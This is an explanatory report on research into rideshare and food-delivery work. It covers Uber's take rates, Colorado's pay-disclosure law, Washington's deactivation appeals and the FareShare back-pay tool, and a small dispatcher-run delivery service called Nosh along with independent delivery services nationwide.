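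The law sets no minimum pay and no limit on what Uber keeps. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1273* (2026) would have capped the take rate at 20% of each fare, after excluding tips, tolls, taxes and airport fees. The bill's findings cite "anecdotal reports" of 60% and 70% rather than FairFare's averages. At FairFare's average price, the cap would have raised base pay from $13.60 to about $17 a trip. Hartfield said Uber would have to double its prices. Uber would need a pre-tip price of about $37 instead of $22 to keep collecting $7.44 a trip under the cap, so his claim has some basis, but it assumes that Uber couldn't accept less per trip.

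Members of the drivers' union testified for the cap, and Uber and Lyft testified against it. The bill passed a House committee 7 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1273* (2026), before a Senate committee rejected it 6 to 3 on May 12, 2026. Opponents had cited research on Seattle that found higher mandatory pay rates attracted more drivers and reduced demand, leaving drivers with fewer trips and lower earnings. Take rates alone can't answer that objection, because they don't measure how long drivers wait between trips.

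### Has Uber complied?

Uber sued three weeks before the disclosure rules took effect, arguing that they violated its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block them, according to The Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber's challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). Rostain notes in *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* that the judge still thought the rules on timing and on de-emphasizing other information might be a substantial burden. Uber and Colorado settled in November 2025 without disclosing the terms, Bloomberg Law reports in *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025).

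The best evidence of how the disclosures work in practice comes from a test ride that a reporter took in the law's first month, described in Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks*. An emailed summary with a tipping option arrived one minute after the ride, but Uber's app still hadn't loaded the fare screen after five minutes. Elliott Awatt, a driver and union member, said the information loaded quickly on his side and that his tips had stayed the same or gone up. Lyft's changes caused almost no difficulty. One ride and one driver's account aren't enough to tell how often Uber complies.

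Uber also stopped letting riders tip during trips and withdrew several rewards, including priority support and the option to choose a preferred area. Uber blamed the law, while Awatt called the changes retaliation. The state's guidance partly supports both views. Companies can't restrict support or area preferences because a driver turns down offers, and Uber had reserved area preferences for drivers with high acceptance rates. But Uber could have kept the rewards and based them on something else, such as the number of rides completed. The guidance also allows tipping during a ride, as long as the rider has seen the expected price and driver's pay.

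Companies that break the disclosure rules can owe $1,000 to each affected driver or rider, plus fines of $100 per violation. From August 1, 2026, they must also send the state data twice a year on a sample of trips and on each driver's time, miles and pay. The public can request these records, with drivers' identities removed. The records fall well short of the transparency report the Princeton group wants, but they could be used to check FairFare's results without relying on volunteers.

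### How the results compare with other studies

A British study, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), gives a clearer comparison of Uber's cut before and after a pricing change. Binns, Stein and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers from 2016 to 2024, working with Worker Info Exchange, which this time obtained drivers' records through legal data requests. Uber took a fixed 25% of British fares until early 2023, when it introduced dynamic pricing in London and began setting the rider's price and the driver's pay separately. Over the following year, its median cut rose, and its cut on some trips reached 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour and spent more time waiting. According to NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025), the study found that hourly earnings before expenses fell from £22.20 to £19.06 and that Uber's take rate was around 30%.

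Binns and colleagues could count waiting time, so their study is more informative about drivers' incomes than FairFare is. But they can't rule out that something else, such as a growing number of drivers, caused part of the decline.

Estimates of Uber's take rate in the United States disagree even on whether it has risen or fallen. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that it rose from about 32% at the start of upfront pricing to 42% by the end of 2024, while FairFare's estimate fell to about 24% that year. According to The Rideshare Guy, Sherman's data covered about 50,000 trips by three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Three drivers are too few to represent the country. Uber disputes Sherman's numbers and says it kept an average of 21% in the third quarter of 2025. The figures may differ partly because they are based on different definitions of Uber's share. FairFare's sample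 is larger than Sherman's, but its discrepancies make it a poor basis for settling the disagreement.

None of these studies shows how disclosure affects drivers' pay. The closest evidence comes from Lyft, which in February 2024 began telling drivers how it had divided each fare and guaranteeing them at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after external fees. Lyft made these changes in some markets three months earlier than in others. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) used the delay to compare drivers in and around Los Angeles, using data from Lyft on 47 million rides. Drivers who got the changes early drove for Lyft between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours a week, and earned more per hour and per trip.

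Lyft introduced the guarantee and the disclosures together, so disclosure may have contributed little to the gains. Li and colleagues think some drivers responded better to the guarantee. Their preliminary results also suggest that some of the extra hours came from drivers who switched from competing apps, which wouldn't happen if a law imposed the same terms on every company. The guarantee may also be less generous than it sounds; NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) objects that Lyft subtracts unspecified costs and fees before calculating the 70%.

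By December 2025, FairFare had collected data on four million rides from more than 1,000 accounts, well beyond the dataset in the paper, and Schwarz described it as still in use. Drivers in Seattle also use it to print the 12 weeks of earnings records they need to claim compensation for a wrongful deactivation. The researchers have said they want to replace Argyle with their own way of collecting data, because FairFare can calculate a take rate only if it can get the rider's price.

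## Contesting deactivations and studying locally run delivery services

When Uber or Lyft wrongly deactivates a driver in Washington State, the company can owe that driver back pay. The Princeton group built FareShare on top of FairFare to calculate the amount for Drivers Union, which represents drivers in their appeals. A three-month trial suggests that FareShare can save the union's lawyers a lot of time. The trial didn't measure whether drivers recovered more money or got back to work sooner.

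In earlier research on small food delivery services, the group studied a quicker way to contest the software's decisions, which is to ask a dispatcher to change them on the spot.

### How a Washington driver appeals

Washington's system began with a Seattle ordinance that took effect in July 2021, which Rao and colleagues call the first of its kind in the country. A 2022 state law replaced it with a statewide deactivation process starting in January 2023. Under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-128-99100*, each rideshare company must agree on an appeals process with the state's Driver Resource Center, and the state must approve the agreement. Drivers Union runs the center under a contract with the Department of Labor & Industries (L&I). Uber was the first company to sign an agreement, which affected about 35,000 drivers, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal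 with Washington state for driver appeal process*.

An appeal can go through four stages:

1. **Notice.** The company tells the driver in writing why it deactivated the account, which policy the driver broke, how long the deactivation will last and how to reach the center.
2. **Intake.** A union representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's first language, and collects messages, emails and earnings records.
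3. **Negotiation.** The union's lawyers ask the company for its reasons and try to settle. Most cases end here.
4. **Arbitration.** A panel that includes a neutral member acceptable to both sides decides whether the company had just cause. Its decisions are binding, and it can award back pay.

L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* says that drivers can use this process only if a lockout lasts at least three consecutive days. It also rules out appeals over allegations of discrimination, harassment, assault or deliberate fraud, and over alleged intoxication while the company investigates for up to ten business days.

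These exclusions apply whether or not the allegation is true. A driver whom a passenger falsely accuses of assault may have no appeal under this process, even though such an accusation is serious and hard to disprove. Seattle's original ordinance let companies remove a driver immediately over an allegation of sexual assault, but still allowed the driver a hearing. It called for rules to protect passengers' privacy and safety when such cases went to arbitration.

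### Calculating lost pay

The union bases its claims on what the driver earned in the 12 weeks before the deactivation:

**Lost pay = earnings over the previous 84 days ÷ 84 × days deactivated**

A driver who earned $8,400 in those 84 days averaged $100 a day. If the company locked them out for 60 days, it owes $6,000 before interest. Because the formula divides by calendar days, a driver who was ill for three of the 12 weeks gets a lower daily average.

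Rao and colleagues write that the award carries 12% interest. The Seattle City Council's ordinance sets that rate per year, starting from the date the money was first due. If each day's $100 was due that day, the interest would be only about $60 when the lockout ended, not the $720 a reader could assume from a flat 12%. If the driver then waited another six months to be paid, the interest would grow by about $360.

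If the company neither provides earnings records nor accepts the driver's, Seattle's rules set a fallback of $200 a day, rising with inflation. In the example above, the fallback would double the award to $12,000. So a company has good reason to produce records for a driver who earned less than $200 a day, while a driver who earned more needs their own records. The state law only requires the parties to agree on a formula, but the union still uses the 84-day average.

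### What the trial found

Before FareShare, union staff scrolled through the earnings pages on a driver's phone and photographed 12 weeks of pay. The legal team typed the figures into a spreadsheet and worked out the interest with a separate tool. It was easy to copy figures from the wrong year, and a missing week could mean another appointment.

Drivers using FareShare link their Uber or Lyft accounts through Argyle, the payroll data service that FairFare also uses. A lawyer enters the deactivation date, and the software calculates the lost pay and produces a report for arbitration.

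During the trial, which ran from December 31, 2024, to March 31, 2025, 122 users linked 178 accounts. Of these, 143 synced (78 from Uber and 65 from Lyft) and 35 failed. Most of the failures involved Uber accounts and came from errors at Argyle that the researchers couldn't fix. At most 31% of the linked Uber accounts failed to sync.

When the tool worked, collecting earnings data at intake took 2–3 minutes instead of 20–25. Preparing a report took about 2 minutes instead of 2–3 hours, not counting the 2 to 24 hours that trip data took to load. Staff estimated the earlier times. The new times come largely from a March 2025 visit to the union's office, where the researchers watched seven representatives sign up ten drivers and watched two lawyers produce reports.

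Rao and colleagues say FareShare "could" cut documentation time by more than 95%, but that estimate assumes representatives stop taking screenshots, and they kept taking them. One said, "We still collect data the same way." The lawyers had asked for several kinds of evidence and weren't yet sure the accounts were syncing correctly. Suppose a case once needed 25 minutes of screenshots and two and a half hours of paperwork. If the representative still takes the screenshots and also signs the driver up, the total falls from 175 minutes to about 30, a saving of 83%. The legal team gets all of that saving, while representatives have the extra step of signing drivers up.

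The lawyers also found uses for the data that the researchers hadn't planned. In one case, they used a trip's coordinates to confirm a ride in Vancouver, Washington, that the company had left out of its records. They also used drivers' Uber data to open negotiations with Lyft. These examples come from a few conversations, but they suggest that an independent copy of the records may be as useful to the union as the faster calculations.

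### Consent, security warnings and technical support

Drivers who signed up had to agree to take part in a university study and separately choose to share their data with the union. The consent language intimidated some, particularly those who weren't fluent in English. Others missed the "Share" button, which left the lawyers without the data. Representatives often completed the sign-up themselves on the driver's phone.

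Organizers wanted drivers' data to be shared with the union by default, with a trusted representative explaining the terms. That would be quicker, but a driver who has just lost their income and needs the union's help can't easily refuse. The researchers suggest offering FareShare as a service. The union would choose its own form of consent, and academics would get data through a separate agreement. This seems better than either arrangement if drivers can still refuse the research, since claiming back pay requires them to share pay records but not to join a study.

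Linking an account could also trigger a security email from Uber. One driver in Seattle was warned about a sign-in from Chicago and feared being locked out. Another driver, Gregory Hardin, interviewed by Walk-Morris (2026) in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, said that Uber flagged his account after he logged in from a new iPhone and deactivated it two weeks after he bought the phone. His experience shows why reassurance from a union representative might not be enough to ease that fear, though it doesn't show that linking through Argyle is dangerous.

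When syncing failed, the lawyers couldn't tell why, and they stopped using the tool for some cases. One said the union would need "an IT guy who does this". The researchers ran a debugging session during their visit, but a union that relies on a university for repairs could lose the tool when the grant ends or the students leave.

### Why reinstatement rates differ so much

A 2023 study by Lindsey Schwartz and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that 80% of Washington drivers who qualified for representation between July 2021 and December 2023 had their deactivations overturned. The union says it has helped more than 1,400 drivers get their accounts back and recovered about $3.5 million.

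The pattern appears to be reversed in Chicago. City data that Walk-Morris reported in September 2026 show that platforms removed more than 30,000 drivers between January 2019 and July 2026 and reinstated fewer than 4% of them.

The two percentages have different denominators. Chicago's covers everyone the platforms removed, including those who never appealed, those who found other work and those who had done something dangerous. Washington's covers only drivers who qualified for representation. Drivers facing excluded allegations wouldn't qualify, and under Seattle's ordinance the center could decide whose cases to take, which probably raised its success rate. If 1,000 drivers lose access, 100 qualify for representation and 80 of those win, the success rate is 80% among represented drivers but 8% among all the drivers removed.

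Chicago's figure may also partly reflect how the city licenses drivers. NBC Chicago reported similar data, in which 3.7% of drivers had their rideshare chauffeur's license reinstated over five years. City law provides for a hearing before a driver loses that license, but drivers allege that deactivation suspends it automatically, with no clear way to appeal.

So the comparison can't show how much Washington's law improves a driver's chances. The 80% figure suggests that many deactivations don't hold up once someone challenges them with a lawyer's help, but it doesn't mean that four in five deactivations are mistakes. The figure leaves out everyone who didn't qualify, and a company may settle a case to avoid the cost of arbitration.

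Illinois may soon provide a better test. In August 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that lets drivers unionize and makes an appeals process possible. Because Chicago already counts all removals, researchers could compare the city's reinstatement rate before and after drivers get representation.

Uber says people review every appeal, but human reviewers can also make mistakes. In a case covered by ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder*, the company said a person, not AI, had mistaken a driver's provisional license for a fake. She lost three months of work before Uber apologized and paid her estimated lost earnings. A driver in her position needs someone outside the company who can overrule the decision, whether a person or a program made it.

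### What human dispatchers did at Nosh

An appeals panel works slowly and considers only the most serious decisions. Food couriers also have smaller problems with software throughout the day, over routes, waits and assignments. *Understanding Human Intervention in the Platform Economy* (Dalal, Chiem and colleagues, 2023), which Monroy-Hernández co-authored, examines how people handled such problems at Nosh, a small delivery service in Colorado. Between August and December 2021, the researchers interviewed ten customers, seven restaurateurs, six couriers and five administrators in and around Fort Collins and Boulder.

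Local restaurants finance each branch of Nosh. A restaurant that invests about $5,000 gets a vote on how the branch operates and pays a 15% commission on orders, while other restaurants pay around 20%. Restaurateurs said the big apps charged about 30% on average. Nosh calls itself a cooperative but isn't legally one, and couriers don't get a vote.

Software assigned Nosh's orders and planned its routes, but dispatchers watched for problems and could override the software. One courier had already picked up a meal when a second restaurant fell behind because its staff had forgotten to start a timer in the app. The first meal would have gone cold if the courier had waited. The courier contacted a dispatcher, who changed the route so the courier could deliver the first order separately without a penalty. Dispatchers also reassigned distant orders that came in near the end of a courier's shift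 and calmed couriers who were angry with restaurants.

Nosh let couriers use their own judgment. Another courier remembered that DoorDash's app, in contrast, tracked his movements and warned that it would reassign his order if he didn't head to the restaurant, even when the food wouldn't be ready for a long time.

Couriers also gained more predictable pay. They submitted their preferred hours a week in advance, received scheduled shifts and could drop a shift without penalty. If their earnings fell below the local minimum wage, Nosh made up the difference, unless they had gamed the system by rejecting orders. With a minimum wage of $15 an hour, for example, a courier who made $45 in a four-hour shift would get another $15.

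Part of this security came from limiting the number of couriers on each shift. One courier liked Nosh because fewer drivers competed for orders than on DoorDash, where there could be hundreds. This limit can improve the job for the couriers Nosh schedules, but it also means Nosh can't offer work to everyone who wants to log on.

The study is good evidence of what dispatchers did, because couriers and administrators described the same kinds of intervention. It is weaker evidence that Nosh was a better place to work, because Nosh's founder helped recruit participants through the company's email list, those who responded had strong opinions, and only six were couriers. The researchers also didn't compare pay records from Nosh and the larger apps.

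### Why small services stay small

Nosh's administrators typically used four programs at once during a shift, and restaurants needed a separate tablet for Nosh orders. One administrator said the system would "break the business" in a big city. Dalal and colleagues argue that the big apps would struggle to copy Nosh, which can trust its couriers to change a route because it interviews them before hiring them. DoorDash lets people sign up and start, and some of its thousands of couriers might abuse the freedom to change routes. DoorDash would also have to pay for local dispatchers, and its investors reward growth.

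Large companies don't work this way for these reasons, but they might be able to. A law could require a company to provide a person who can reverse a penalty, much as Washington requires a panel for deactivations.

The group then looked for services like Nosh across the country. In *Mapping the Landscape of Independent Food Delivery Platforms in the United States*, Liu, Liaqat and colleagues (2024) counted a service as independent if it delivered for more than one restaurant and wasn't Uber Eats, DoorDash or Grubhub. They found 495 by searching news articles, the web, Google's app store and a trade association's membership list. Every state except Vermont had at least one. Not all the independent services were local. Of the 328 whose restaurants the researchers could map, 153 served a single continuous area, while ten operated in more than ten states.

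By the time of the study, 128 of the 495 were no longer taking orders. Some had run out of money or couriers, but others had merged, sold to a larger company or closed temporarily.

The researchers also surveyed owners and managers, and 29 services responded. Closed businesses were unlikely to answer, so the results probably make the industry look healthier than it was. Even so, only 14 of the 22 services that answered a question about profit were profitable in the previous quarter. Twenty respondents were unhappy with their software, most of which came from outside vendors. One had been quoted $180,000 to $200,000 for a custom system.

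The most common problem was a shortage of couriers, which 17 of 24 respondents reported. This is surprising if these services treat couriers better than the big apps do, but the most likely explanation is that they didn't have enough work to offer. More than half received 200 orders or fewer in the week before the survey. A service with 160 orders a week and eight couriers can give each only 20 deliveries, and customers will leave if there are too few couriers to deliver on time.

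The survey was of owners rather than couriers, and it contains little about pay. Commissions varied too widely to assume that independent services were always fairer to restaurants. Some services charged nothing, while fixed rates ranged from 3% to 40%. The top rate is higher than the 30% that restaurants complain about on the big apps.

Monroy-Hernández hopes customers will support alternatives to the mainstream delivery and rideshare services. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that as these develop, people can choose "locally owned and operated" services, and he compared this to shopping at a farmers' market instead of Walmart. Some of Nosh's customers had chosen it over the mainstream services because they thought it treated restaurants and couriers more ethically. But the researchers found these customers through Nosh's mailing list, so their responses don't show how many other people would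 switch. In 2022, the three largest companies had more than 90% of the market.

The app his lab is building could reach customers who have never heard of their local service, and more orders would help with the courier shortage. But the app wouldn't fix the software or pay for dispatchers. Both studies cover the period during and soon after the pandemic, when demand for delivery was unusual, so their counts may be out of date.

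### The missing evidence on large delivery apps

None of this research measures conditions on DoorDash, Uber Eats or Grubhub. The group's interview study of drivers excluded people who only make deliveries, FairFare's analysis removed food deliveries, and FareShare was built for rideshare claims. The Nosh study's information about DoorDash comes mostly from the memories of people who had chosen an alternative.

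Washington's statewide appeals process is also for rideshare drivers. Mondaq's *Additional Protections for Seattle App-Based Workers Take Effect on January 1, 2025* describes a separate Seattle law that gives app-based workers a right to challenge a deactivation and requires companies to explain how to use their own challenge process. A study of those challenges could show whether couriers do as well as the drivers the union represents.

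Pay would be harder to study because a delivery app takes money from the restaurant as well as the customer. Argyle can retrieve DoorDash records, so the group could probably collect couriers' earnings much as FairFare collects drivers'. Those records may not show the restaurant's commission, which at 30% would be $9 on a $30 meal. To calculate how much of the money the app keeps, researchers would also need records from restaurants.
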